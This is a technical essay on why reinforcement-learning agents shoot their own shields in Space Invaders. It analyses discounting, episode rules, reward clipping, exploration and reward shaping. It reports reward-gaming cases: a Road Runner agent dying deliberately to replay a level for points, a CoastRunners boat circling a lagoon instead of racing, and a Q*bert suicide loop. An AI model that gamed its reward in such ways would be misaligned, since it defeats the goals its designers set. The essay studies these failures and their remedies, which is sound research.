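With the illustrative numbers and γ = 0.99, an agent with three lives has a value of 4.98 with the shield and 4.89 without it, so the shield is worth only 0.09. It is worth 0.27 when two lives remain and 0.59 on the last life. If each new life also brought a new shield, the first shield would be worth only 0.02.

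The same shield has a large effect on the score. If the hole lasts through all three lives, the agent can expect to hit 37.5 aliens instead of 75. The discounted return barely changes, because rewards resume as soon as the next life starts and those lost at the end of the game are so distant that they are discounted to almost nothing. An agent with three lives would gain from damaging the shield even if this only let it hit an alien sooner, rather than hit an extra one. Hitting an alien now instead of ten decisions later adds just under 0.10 to the discounted return, slightly more than the shield is worth.

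The alternative is to treat each lost life as the end of the training episode, as Saunders and colleagues did. The 2015 version of deep Q-learning also used this rule, and Roderick and colleagues found it essential when they tried to reproduce its results. In Breakout, their agent's score rose much faster with the rule. The agent without it reached a similar level about halfway through training, but its scores varied more. In Seaquest, a submarine game with longer episodes, the agent with the rule did better throughout.

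Under this rule, an agent that loses a life forfeits all the return it could still expect, but that return is finite, and discounting makes it smaller. The agent in the worked example trains under the rule and still doubles its risk of death for one extra alien. Roderick and colleagues therefore overstate the rule's effect when they write that it effectively informs the agent that losing a life "should be avoided at all costs". *Observe and Look Further* says more cautiously that the rule makes the agent risk averse.

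The rule makes a shield more valuable within the current life but gives it no value after that. Roderick and colleagues observe that in Breakout, each new life starts with the bricks left from the last one. If holes in the Space Invaders shields also persist after a death, they harm later lives too, but a learner whose return stops at death doesn't count that harm.

Researchers disagree about whether to use this rule. Machado and colleagues acknowledge that agents often struggle to learn the significance of losing a life when only the end of the game counts. They still recommend that approach, because the rule relies on game-specific information and can reduce performance. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software library for such experiments, reports that the rule improved results in some of the simpler games. The library leaves it off by default, partly because an agent that trains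 under it cannot learn the true consequences of losing a life.

Castro notes that the rule is off by default in Dopamine and Gymnasium but on in CleanRL and StableBaselines3, and he shows that it can change an agent's performance considerably. In the illustrative calculation, switching the rule on makes the first life's shield worth 0.59 instead of 0.09. Two researchers could therefore both say they trained DQN on Space Invaders, yet have given their agents very different incentives to protect the shields.

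Another option, which Saunders and colleagues chose, is to end the episode for the learner at each death without restarting the game. The agent continues into its next life and gathers experience from later parts of the game, but the learning target leaves out rewards that come after the death. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) describes this as giving the agent a negative signal for losing a life. The paper compares agents with and without this information and concludes that their scores are not comparable.

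### What clipping changes

Reward clipping adds no direct incentive to damage a shield, because a shot that hits only the shield earns 0 with or without clipping. But clipping does change the value of the targets, which affects how much the agent can gain by shooting through a hole and how much it stands to lose later.

In the worked example every target counts as 1. Suppose instead that the agent's rewards are not clipped, that the average hit is worth 20 points (again an invented figure), and that breaking the shield lets the agent hit the 200-point command ship, worth ten average hits, ten decisions later. Measured in average hits, the agent gains 9.0 and loses 0.59 at γ = 0.99, and gains 9.9 and loses 6.67 at γ = 0.999, so it breaks the shield in both cases. Without discounting it would gain 10 and lose 12.5, so it should keep the shield.

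The result is different if the extra target is an alien worth 10 points, or half an average hit. At γ = 0.99, the agent without clipping would gain 0.45 and lose 0.59 by breaking the shield, so it keeps the shield. With clipping, the 10-point alien counts as a full hit, so the agent breaks the shield. Clipping therefore makes damage more attractive when the extra target is worth few points and less attractive when it is worth many.

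Such changes also affect what agents do in other games. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) introduced Pop-Art, which automatically rescales the learning targets so that training stays manageable without clipping. In Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game where ghosts are worth far more than pellets, the agent trained with clipping showed no preference for ghosts, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt them and scored higher.

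In Time Pilot, however, restoring the true rewards lowered the score. The unclipped agent went straight for a valuable mothership, which took it to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that earned more points in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attributed this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents look only a dozen or so seconds ahead. A large reward in the near future can draw a short-sighted agent into danger, and clipping happens to hide how large the reward is. Across 57 games, the unclipped Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped one in 32.

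Many later Atari agents don't clip rewards. They keep the true rewards but compress the action values with a mathematical function, which *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes as the dominant way of handling unclipped rewards in these games. Clipping is still familiar enough that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns it can hide important trade-offs.

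*Back to Basics* (2018), by Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, reports an older result for Space Invaders from a different kind of training. It used evolution strategies, which do not estimate the value of individual actions. In each round, the program made 798 slightly altered copies of a neural network, let each play one game, and combined the best 50 into the network for the next round. It ranked the copies by their score over the whole game, including all lives, with no clipping.

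The best of the resulting Space Invaders agents hit the command ship every time it appeared. Chrabaszcz and colleagues attribute this to the unclipped rewards, which they say led their agents to concentrate on high-scoring behaviour, sometimes at the expense of the game's main aim. This is reasonable, since clipped rewards give an agent no special reason to prefer the ship to an alien. But their agents also trained without a discount factor and without stopping at each death, so the result does not isolate the effect of clipping. It also does not show how the best agent treated its shields.

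Selecting copies by final score should also remove the short-sightedness in the worked example, because a copy that gives up 12.5 later aliens for one now will score less on average. But when each copy plays only one game, luck can easily hide a difference of that size.

### Damage that earns points

In all these cases, the score neither rewards nor penalises damage to the shield. Any gain comes from the targets the agent can hit as a result. Some games reward the damage, or the behaviour that causes it, much more directly.

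For example, the Road Runner agent of Saunders and colleagues dies on purpose because the death itself brings reward, by letting it repeat part of the first level. Dying raises its expected score whenever it expects more points from repeating that stretch and playing on with one life fewer than from staying alive and going on to the second level. An agent that keeps dying on the first level gets little practice on the second, which presumably keeps the points it expects from going on low.

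The agent can learn this exploit only if its return includes the points it earns after dying. Ending the learning target at each death, which makes a shield more valuable in Space Invaders, would also remove the reward for dying to repeat a stretch in Road Runner.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues found a related trick in Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of blocks. Their agent lured an enemy to the edge and jumped off, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so it could keep repeating the cycle. This is hard to call self-harm, because the agent regains the life and keeps the points. Short-sightedness does not explain the behavior, because training used the score from the whole game.

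CoastRunners is a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course, with no direct reward for making progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that found an isolated lagoon and circled there, repeatedly knocking over three targets and timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

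The fires and crashes in the lagoon earned nothing, unlike the death in Road Runner. They were side effects of a high-scoring route, and they set the agent back too little to make it leave. In this respect they resemble holes in a shield. But breaking the shield in the worked example lowers the final score, while circling the lagoon earned the agent more than it could have earned by finishing the race normally. A longer planning horizon would therefore not have changed the agent's behavior.

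### What a corrected reward would cure

If the CoastRunners agent earned points for progress along the course and for finishing, it would no longer gain by circling the lagoon. Adding only a penalty for crashes might just teach it to circle more carefully. OpenAI also suggests learning from human demonstrations, from human feedback, or from many similar games, which might convey that the point of a race is to finish it. It warns that a reward inferred from other games could be faulty as well. For instance, an agent used to small penalties for leaving the road might wrongly assume they are also small where the stakes are higher.

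In Road Runner, a penalty for dying on the first level would remove the exploit if it exceeded the difference between A and B. The agent would still have to learn the second level. The scoring may not be the problem in the long run, since a player who masters that level probably scores more by staying alive.

In the worked example, the error comes from the discount. The score needs no correction, since the agent loses 12.5 aliens and gains one by breaking the shield. A large enough penalty for each shield shot would stop the agent, but it would also discourage cutting a slit when doing so raises the score. Raising the discount factor to 0.995 reverses the decision without that side effect, provided the agent can still learn reliably.

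Even without either change, a careless shot at the shield lowers the discounted return if the shot gains nothing and the shield has any value to the agent. An agent that keeps firing such shots is either acting at random or has not learned what the shield is worth.

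## How exploration and incomplete learning keep the habit alive

The 2017 Space Invaders agent fired some of its shots at random and others because it rated firing as the best action. Saunders and colleagues suggested that it never became good enough to learn to spare its shields, but they did not explain what prevented this. Several obstacles are plausible given the agent's settings and learning rule. Experiments on other games have demonstrated some of them, though applying those results to shield shots is an inference.

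### How much of the firing was random

The agent trained for 2.5 million steps. Adding up the three periods of its exploration schedule (constant at 1, falling to 0.01, then constant again) gives the expected number of random actions:

25,000 × 1 + 1,225,000 × (1 + 0.01) / 2 + 1,250,000 × 0.01 ≈ 656,000

About half of these random choices, or 328,000, pressed the fire button. Many released no shot because the previous one was still in the air.

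If only one press in 33 had sent a shot into a shield, random play alone would account for ten thousand shield shots. The total that Saunders and colleagues report therefore doesn't show whether the trained agent chose to shoot its shields often or hardly ever.

Counting shield hits separately for each half of training would be more informative. About 98 per cent of the random actions fell in the first half. In the second half the agent took some 12,500 random actions, of which about 6,250 included fire. If it hit its shields far more than 6,250 times in that half, the excess must have come from shots it rated best. Even a lower count could have come mainly from those shots, since the agent often fires at random when it isn't under a shield.

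Random play also damages the shields more than the number of fire-button presses would suggest, because the cannon can fire again sooner after a shot hits a shield. A random player that spends equal time under the shields and in the open will therefore fire more shots into the shields than past them.

### What the agent had to learn from

The random actions also filled the agent's memory. Learning began at step 50,000 and drew samples of 32 steps from the most recent million. The schedule determines how much of that memory was random at each point:

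| Training step | Exploration rate | Random share of stored actions |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.98 | 99% |
| 500,000 | 0.62 | 82% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.21 | 62% |
| 1,250,000 | 0.01 | 41% |
| 1,500,000 | 0.01 | 24% |
| 2,000,000 | 0.01 | 4% |
| 2,500,000 | 0.01 | 1% |

Random shots do not teach the agent to shoot at random, because the Q-learning target uses the best next action, whatever the agent actually did next. Random play also helps the agent compare shooting with holding fire, since a random player under a shield does each equally often. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the usual reason for exploring more at the start of training, which is that early exploration uncovers useful behaviour and later play refines the estimates around better policies.

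Random play almost never produces a long stretch behind an intact shield. The chance that a random player spends ten decisions (two-thirds of a second) under a shield without firing is about one in a thousand. Meanwhile, the aliens wear the shields down from above. *Using reinforcement learning to design an AI assistant* (2021) describes how the aliens in the original arcade game also speed up as their numbers fall. If the Atari version behaves similarly, cover is most useful late in a wave, when a random player has presumably lost most of it or died. The memory would then hold few examples of late play under a good shield.

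The shortage gets worse if the agent rates firing as the best action under a shield when the random phase ends. At an exploration rate of 0.01, it then holds its fire under a shield only once in 200 decisions. By step 2,250,000, the older, more varied experience has dropped out of memory, leaving little to correct a low estimate of the value of holding fire.

Reducing exploration more slowly might help, but the evidence comes from a distant field. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) varied how quickly a DQN agent's exploration rate fell. The schedule made no difference with 64 possible actions, but exploring for longer helped with 1,024. The schedule may still matter in Space Invaders, even though the game has only six actions. To learn what a shield is worth, the agent has to go many steps without shooting it, and there are about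 60 million possible sequences of ten actions.

### Why firing looks good under a shield

In the open, only firing leads to points, so the estimates for the three firing actions rise above the others. The network computes all six estimates from the same final layer of 512 hidden units, so an update that raises the value of firing on one screen also raises it on other screens that activate the same units. Moving the cannon from just beside a shield to just under it changes a few pixels, so the high estimate for firing is likely to carry over until the network has had enough experience from under the shield to separate the two estimates.

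The combined actions make this worse. An agent leaving the shield can move right or move right while firing, which takes no longer. In the open, moving while firing is usually better. Under the shield, the two actions differ only by the damage, which in the earlier illustration was worth 0.03 against a total value of about 4, so a slight bias towards firing is enough to make the agent fire.

Nobody has traced this carry-over in a Space Invaders network, but Blüml and colleagues found that agents rely heavily on firing in River Raid, where the player flies a jet along a river. In one of their variations of the game, the jet can shoot only at obstacles it cannot avoid, though it can still score by dodging. Five agents trained on the original game scored 86 to 95 per cent lower in this version, while people scored higher. The agents had apparently learned to shoot when they could have steered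 around obstacles instead.

Blüml and colleagues' Pong results show that a mistaken association can survive long training. The opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, and agents learn to judge the ball's position from the paddle. When the opponent instead stood still while the ball approached the agent, DQN's score fell from 19 to −15 and PPO's from 18 to −15. These agents had trained far longer than the 2017 Space Invaders agent. Extra training does not remove an association that never lowers the agent's score during training, and one that lowers it only slightly may last almost as long.

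### How the harm gets lost on the way back

The loss from a hit through a damaged shield moves back towards the shot that caused the damage by only one step per update. In the 2017 agent, the target values came from a copy of the network that stayed fixed between refreshes, with a refresh interval of 10,000. If each state had its own entry in a table, the loss from a hit 200 steps after the shot would need 200 refreshes to reach it. Training allowed at most 245 refreshes, enough to carry the loss back through about 16 seconds of play. A neural network can need fewer refreshes because it generalises between neighbouring screens, but it must then also detect a few missing pixels in a shield.

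The signal is also weak compared with the noise. In the discount example of the previous section, an intact shield halved the risk of death and was worth 0.59. Half of the deaths behind a broken shield would have happened anyway. If hits and deaths occur independently at each decision, the return from one life has a standard deviation σ of about 1.93. To detect a difference d between two averages at two standard errors, an observer needs roughly

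n = 8σ² / d²

lives of each kind. For the whole shield, that is about 86. For a single shot that does one-twentieth of the damage, it is about 33,000, whereas the agent would live only 5,000 to 10,000 lives in 2.5 million steps. It could easily learn that a missing shield is bad and still not learn that one shot is.

Q-learning can do better than this because it does not have to compare whole lives. Once it has accurate values for slightly damaged shields, it can estimate the harm a shot does from the value of the next state. But the calculation shows how hard it is to learn those values.

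Delayed rewards remain a problem for newer agents. Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, note that the longer the delay between an action and its reward, the more play an agent needs to connect the two. They tested this in Crafter, a game in which players gather resources and make tools, by withholding the rewards for technological achievements until the end of the episode. PPO performed close to the level of a random player at all four maximum episode lengths, from 150 to 1,000 steps.

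They also tried a remedy in which a language model read the completed episode and identified the earlier events that had contributed to the outcome. A program then moved the reward to those events without changing the total. Agents trained this way did better than agents trained with PPO throughout, and at 1,000 steps they scored about twice as much as agents trained with another method of redistributing reward.

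Crafter with a single final reward is a harder setting than Space Invaders, where points arrive all the time, but it does provide a reward to trace back. A fatal hit in Space Invaders has a reward of 0, and the procedure of Corcoll and colleagues redistributes only nonzero rewards. It would assign the hole in the shield no blame for the hit unless the experimenter first added a penalty for dying.

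### Why sparing one shot is not enough

An agent that always shoots its shields gains little from holding its fire once. Suppose it is about to lose the shield anyway, and one act of restraint postpones the loss by a single decision. With the illustrative numbers, that decision carries a risk of death of 0.002 instead of 0.004, so the gain is

0.99 × 0.002 × 3.58 ≈ 0.007

where 3.58 is the value of playing on without the shield. Keeping the shield for the rest of the life is worth 0.59, but only an agent that holds its fire many times in a row can collect that. Small improvements to the policy bring almost no reward, although a large one would.

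It is unclear whether more exploration or more training would get an agent out of this position. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025) compared four exploration rates in a simulated decision problem. Lower rates slowed learning but eventually brought the agent closer to the best policy. Without any exploration, it did not converge. The lowest of the four rates was 0.01, which the 2017 agent used for the second half of its training. This suggests that the 2017 agent might have needed more training rather than more exploration.

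More training does not always help. *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation, linear Q-learning* (2025) constructs a problem with one state and two actions in which a linear function estimates the values. Above a certain exploration rate, a solution exists that would produce the best policy, but Q-learning cannot converge to it and can settle on the worse action instead. The example proves that such failures are possible but doesn't show how common they are in large networks. An agent that does learn to spare its shields may also unlearn this through catastrophic forgetting, once examples of the harm become rare in its training data.

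### Games that mislead the learner

In *“Superstition” in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) tested learning agents on four games whose rewards lead away from the best strategy. They trained five agents per game for five million frames each, using A2C, a policy-gradient method closely related to A3C. In earlier trials of 20 million frames, the agents had usually stopped changing within two million. For comparison, they ran six planning programs, which could simulate the game but had only 40 milliseconds to choose each action.

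| Game | A2C | Best of the six planners |
|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins, level 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| DeceptiCoins, level 2 | 3.79 | 4.0 |
| DeceptiCoins, level 3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Invest | 69.6 | 190.1 |
| Flower | 228.9 | 605.0 |
| WaferThinMints | −6.2 | 8.75 |

In DeceptiCoins, the player chooses between a path with a few coins nearby and one with more coins further away, and cannot turn back. The agents learned the better path on the two smallest levels but settled for the nearby coins on the third. That level is hard to explore because the agent must give up a reward it knows before it can find a larger one.

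Invest is closer to the problem of the shields, because an action's immediate effect is the opposite of its later effect. The player gives points to one of three bankers and gets more back after a delay. Untrained agents invested with all three by accident and scored fairly well. As they learned, they began to avoid the immediate loss, and their scores fell. They stopped using the banker with the 90-step delay first, then the 60-step banker and finally the 30-step one. This order matches the length of the delay and not the number of points given, since the 60-step banker took the most.

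The agents later returned to the quickest banker. After investing, they ran to a distant corner and waited for the payment, although they could have reinvested sooner by standing next to the banker. This habit appeared in all five training runs, though the corner varied. Bontrager and colleagues suggest that the agents happened to be in the corner when an early payment arrived and learned to associate the two. A shot into a shield could be wrongly credited in the same way when an alien dies shortly afterwards.

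In Flower, training lowered the agents' scores. A flower's value grows from 0 to 10 points if it is left alone, and the agents became so quick at collecting flowers that none had time to grow. WaferThinMints rewards the player for each of the first nine mints, but the tenth is fatal and loses the player 20 points. Only a small bar on the player's figure shows how many it has eaten. The agents had not finished learning after five million frames, and on average they scored below all six planners.

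That last game resembles firing under a shield because in both, an action that usually earns points becomes harmful in a situation that looks almost the same. The agents had trouble with the game even though the penalty for the tenth mint is immediate and large. But Bontrager and colleagues designed all four games to expose such weaknesses, so we cannot infer from their results how often the weaknesses appear in ordinary games.

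### An audit of trained Atari agents

Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) audited trained agents in ordinary Atari games in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*. (The "shielding" of the title is a look-ahead filter that simulates the next few steps and forbids actions that lead to a state labelled unsafe.) They wrote 43 safety properties by hand, such as not losing a life, not stepping out of bounds in a basketball game and not missing every pin in Bowling. For each property they ran seven agents from 30 starting states, which they created by waiting a different number of steps before giving the agent control. A program detected violations by checking the lives, the score or the colours on the screen.

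An agent counted as satisfying a property only if none of its 30 runs violated it. This happened in 72 of the 301 agent-property combinations. All seven agents violated 24 of the properties, and all seven satisfied only four. The shorter conference version by Giacobbe and colleagues covers 42 properties and six agents, and also reports 24 properties that every agent violated.

The agents in the audit acted deterministically, so leftover random exploration cannot explain the violations. In most cases, either all 30 runs were safe or none was. This pattern suggests settled behaviour, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that committed one violation per game from one that did so constantly, because a single violation was enough to fail a run.

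Agents with higher rewards also had more safe runs (r = 0.69), which fits the suggestion by Saunders and colleagues that better players would learn to protect themselves. Some of this correlation comes from the scoring itself, because an agent that loses lives or misses every pin will usually score less. Although these were some of the best available agents, none of the algorithms was safe in even half of its runs. Two implementations of DQN also differed noticeably, so training details seem to matter too.

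The clearest parallel to shield shots is in Assault, where firing too often within a short time overheats the gun and the player loses a life. Every agent overheated the gun, even though a bar at the lower right of the screen shows the heat and the player can prevent overheating by not firing, even in the last frame before it happens.

Delayed credit probably doesn't explain this, since the loss follows within a few frames of the shot that causes it. The agents may not have learned that the value of firing depends on a small bar in the corner, and the A2C agents seem to have failed in a similar way with the mints. Or the extra shots may have earned nearly as much reward as the agents lost with the life, so that overheating did them little harm.

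Giacobbe and colleagues mention the reward structure and insufficient training as possible causes of the violations in general. They found that agents with the look-ahead filter scored only slightly higher on average, and suggest that training therefore gave agents little incentive to avoid unsafe actions. They audited agents that were already trained and did not vary the reward or the length of training, so these explanations remain conjectures.

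The same kind of experiment could test the explanations for shield shots. Researchers could train several agents that differ in one setting and, at regular intervals, count their shield shots with exploration switched off. If the count fell steadily with longer training, the 2017 agents were not trained for long enough. If it fell only after the researchers removed the actions that combine moving with firing, the main cause would be a habit the agents had learned in the open.

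## Penalties and reward shaping

If an agent learns too slowly from the score that a shield is worth keeping, the experimenter can add a signal to the game's own rewards. The most direct form of this reward shaping subtracts a fixed amount c whenever the player's shot hits a shield. The agent then receives the penalty at the time of the shot instead of hundreds of decisions later. The experimenter still has to decide how large c should be.

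### Sizing a fixed penalty

In the worked example with a discount factor of 0.99, breaking the shield gains the agent 0.90 and loses it 0.59, so a single penalty above 0.31 for breaking it reverses the choice. If breaking the shield takes 20 shots and each shot is penalized, about 0.016 per shot is enough.

The required penalty depends on the training rules. When the training episode continues after a lost life, an agent with three lives values its shield at only 0.09, so the penalty must exceed 0.81. If rewards are not clipped and the hole lets the agent shoot a command ship worth ten average hits, the penalty must exceed 8.

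An experimenter who doesn't know these numbers can choose a penalty so large that no later gain could outweigh it. In a game without negative rewards, the penalty must exceed the largest return the agent could obtain. Saunders and colleagues took this approach, setting the penalty above the best score their agents had achieved without oversight, by 46 points in Pong and 15,000 in Road Runner.

Reward clipping ruled this out in Space Invaders. A clipped penalty cannot exceed 1, while an agent that earned a clipped reward at every decision would have a return of

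1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ) = 100

for γ = 0.99. Raising the discount factor to 0.999, which makes the shield count for more, also raises this ceiling to 1,000.

No real agent comes near a return of 100, because the cannon can normally have only one shot in the air. An agent that never died and hit an alien every 20 decisions would have a return of 5. A penalty of 1 is therefore large in practice, and it easily prevents the trade in the worked example. Shooting the shield can still be worthwhile in some cases. Suppose the aliens have almost worn through a shield, and one more shot from below would open a slit that raises the agent's hits from 0.05 to 0.08 per decision without increasing its 0.002 risk of death per decision. The slit is then worth 0.03 / 0.01198 ≈ 2.5, which exceeds the penalty, so the agent should fire. Cutting the same slit from scratch with 20 consecutive shots would incur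 penalties worth about 18, so the agent should not attempt it.

Subtracting the penalty after clipping would remove the cap. Saunders and colleagues suggest using Pop-Art, a rescaling method, to handle larger penalties, but they warn that deep reinforcement learning may not work well with extreme rewards. Training minimises a squared error, so an error of 100 counts 10,000 times as much as an error of 1.

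A large penalty can also drive the agent out of its cover. Suppose a policy-gradient agent under a shield still fires into it with probability 0.05 at each decision. With c = 1, it loses an average of 0.05 per decision, as much as it earns from aliens in the worked example. Until it holds its fire more reliably, it may do better by staying in the open, without the protection that the penalty was meant to preserve. Q-learning is less prone to this problem because its targets assume the best next action. But the current research version of the game sometimes repeats the previous action, so either kind of agent may be penalized for a shot it did not choose.

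The usable range of penalties differs greatly between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed penalty weights, from 0.3 to 1,000, in five simulated tasks. The agent kept more than 75 per cent of the return it earned without a penalty at weights up to 1 in one task, 10 in two others and 30 in the remaining two. Some of this spread may reflect the units in which each task measures reward and cost, but these units can also differ when an experimenter copies a penalty from another game.

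### Penalties in three games

Saunders and colleagues compared their main method, which blocks catastrophic actions, with a baseline that penalises them. A human overseer blocked every catastrophe during the first phase of the baseline agents' training. After that, the agents could cause catastrophes but received a penalty for each one.

A penalised agent cannot avoid catastrophes altogether, since it has to try a forbidden action, or a similar one, to learn that it is penalised. The researchers hoped that the catastrophe rate would quickly fall to zero. In all three games, the penalised agents caused far fewer catastrophes than the agents with no oversight, but the rate did not appear to be converging to zero in any of them.

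In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty exceeded anything the agent could gain, so a weak penalty cannot explain this. The Road Runner agent still got stuck at unpredictable times with a policy that made it die quickly, and it collected large negative rewards. Evidently, a large enough incentive does not guarantee that the agent will learn to respond to it or keep doing so.

The shield shots in Space Invaders have more possible explanations. The capped penalty may have left some of them worthwhile, and random exploration kept producing others. If a fifth of the roughly 6,250 random fire-button presses in the second half of training sent a shot into a shield, they would add about 1,250 shield shots that no penalty could have prevented. Testing the penalised agent with exploration switched off would show how many shield shots come from its learned policy.

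### Forgetting in Pong

To find out why catastrophes persisted, Saunders and colleagues took a closer look at Pong. They used an agent whose catastrophic moves were blocked, and counted how often it still attempted them. Each attempt brought the penalty. They varied two settings. A stochastic agent samples its actions from the network's probabilities, while a deterministic one always takes the most probable action. A learning rate of 0 freezes the network. These are the long-run results:

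| Choice of action | Learning rate | Attempts per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 0.0001 | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Deterministic | 0.0001 | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Stochastic | 0 | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Deterministic | 0 | 0 (0) |

The figures are for attempts to enter the forbidden zone in Pong. Saunders and colleagues did not run the same test on shots at the agent's own shields in Space Invaders.

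Freezing the network lowered the rate of attempts for both kinds of agent, so the attempts came mainly from the continuing changes to the network. Random sampling doesn't explain them, since the deterministic agent made more attempts than the stochastic agent while learning was switched on. The evidence from freezing is stronger for the deterministic agent, whose rate fell from 0.079 to 0, than for the stochastic agent, whose rate fell by only a little over two standard errors.

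The researchers attributed the agent's repeated mistakes to catastrophic forgetting. Once an agent has learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it produces few examples of what happens there. Updates based on other game states change the same weights and can gradually raise the probability of the forbidden move, until the agent tries it again, receives the penalty and relearns to avoid it. After the ordinary agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action continued to vary between one in a billion and three in ten.

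This drift may also explain why the deterministic agent did worse while learning. Once the forbidden move becomes the most probable, that agent takes it every time until an update corrects the network, whereas a stochastic agent sometimes picks something else. Saunders and colleagues do not test this explanation.

Their table shows that continued learning causes the relapses, but it does not show that they happen because the examples are rare. Noisy updates could make the probabilities drift even if the examples were common. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by storing a fixed set of penalised moves and including some in every update. If the relapses stopped, that would support the forgetting explanation.

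The Space Invaders agent already has some protection of this kind because it learns from a memory of a million steps. The Pong agent used A3C, which learns from recent play. But the protection weakens as the Space Invaders agent improves. If it hits a shield once every 10,000 steps, the memory holds about 100 such shots, and a sample of 32 steps includes one about once in 300 updates. Forgetting is plausible in Space Invaders, though probably slower than in Pong.

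### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

A fixed penalty can change which policy is best. That is an advantage if the aim is to forbid the shot, but it is a drawback if the score already favours keeping the shield and the agent only needs to learn this faster. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that avoids the drawback. The experimenter assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to each reward

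F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves to a lower one. Over an episode that runs from s₀ to s_N, the additions have the discounted sum

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)]

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, under the same power of γ. Only the ends survive:

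total shaping = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Φ(s₀) depends only on where the episode starts, but the other term depends on the agent's actions, because they affect when and where the episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore requires the potential to be 0 in whatever state ends the episode. His counterexample has two endings, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards for reaching them are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

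With the final potential set to 0, shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from every policy's expected return from s₀. This amount is the same for all policies, so their ranking doesn't change and the best policy remains optimal.

The same is true of the action values. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper by Ng and colleagues, starts from the equation that the optimal values satisfy,

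Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where E stands for the expected value. He subtracts Φ(s) from both sides, then adds and subtracts γΦ(s′) on the right:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max(Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the original equation with the shaped reward in place of r and Q − Φ in place of Q. Shaping therefore lowers the values of all six actions in a state by the same amount, so the action with the highest value does not change. Klassen notes that the relation also holds for policies that are not optimal, so a nearly optimal policy in the shaped game is nearly optimal in the original.

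Ng and colleagues also proved that, without assumptions about how the task works, any reward transformation that lacks the potential form can make a worse policy look best in some task. The only exception is rescaling all rewards by a positive factor. A flat penalty for shield shots lacks the potential form because nothing later offsets it.

### A potential for the shield

Suppose a program measures what fraction of the shield is intact, and the experimenter sets Φ to twice that fraction. A shot that reduces the fraction from 0.50 to 0.45 lowers the potential from 1.00 to 0.90, so

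F = 0.99 × 0.90 − 1.00 = −0.109

If the agent waits and the shield stays as it is,

F = 0.99 × 1.00 − 1.00 = −0.01

The shot costs 0.099 more than waiting, and the agent receives that signal as soon as the shot hits.

The advantage of waiting disappears over the rest of the episode. From a state with potential Φ, all later shaping rewards add up to −Φ, so the total is −0.109 − 0.99 × 0.90 = −1 after the shot and −0.01 − 0.99 × 1.00 = −1 after waiting. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the intuition that each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added.

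In the worked example, a potential would not stop the agent from breaking the shield. Breaking the whole shield at once would bring an immediate penalty of 2. An agent that kept the shield intact until dying would lose 0.02 per decision and 2 at death, which also comes to 2 after discounting. Breaking the shield would therefore still be better by 0.31. If breaking it brought no extra alien, keeping it would still be better by 0.59, and the shaping might help the agent discover this sooner.

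Shaping helps early in training, when the learning targets for shooting and waiting would be practically equal without it. With shaping, they differ by 0.099 from the start. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) shows that shaping has the same effect as starting the agent with higher value estimates for states with a higher potential.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that that equivalence was proved for Q-learning with a table of values and should not be assumed for neural networks. A network can also generalize the added penalty for firing under a shield to similar screens where the agent is in the open, just as it can generalize the benefit of firing in the open to screens where the agent is under a shield.

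A good potential is close to the true value of the state. Klassen observes that if Φ equalled the optimal value, all optimal values in the shaped game would be 0, which would make learning easy. In the worked example, an intact shield is worth 0.59, so a potential of twice the intact fraction overstates its value more than threefold. The best policy stays the same, but the agent first has to correct for the overestimate. A scale of 0.59 would start the agent closer to the true value, though an experimenter would have to measure that figure first.

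If the program clips rewards after adding F, it turns both −0.109 and −0.01 into −1, so the agent receives the same reward for shooting its shield as for a quiet moment. The program must therefore add F after clipping. Even then, shaping preserves the best policy for the clipped rewards, which may not be the best policy for the actual score.

The other mistake is to keep the potential of an intact shield when a life ends. In the 2017 set-up, each death ended the learning episode, so an agent that died under a good shield would in effect collect the potential as a reward. With the worked example's numbers and a scale of k instead of 2, dying at the next step would be worth about 0.99k. Playing on would be worth 4.17 + 0.165k, where 0.165 is the average discount on the eventual death. If k were above about 5, the agent would do best to get hit immediately, while the shield was still intact.

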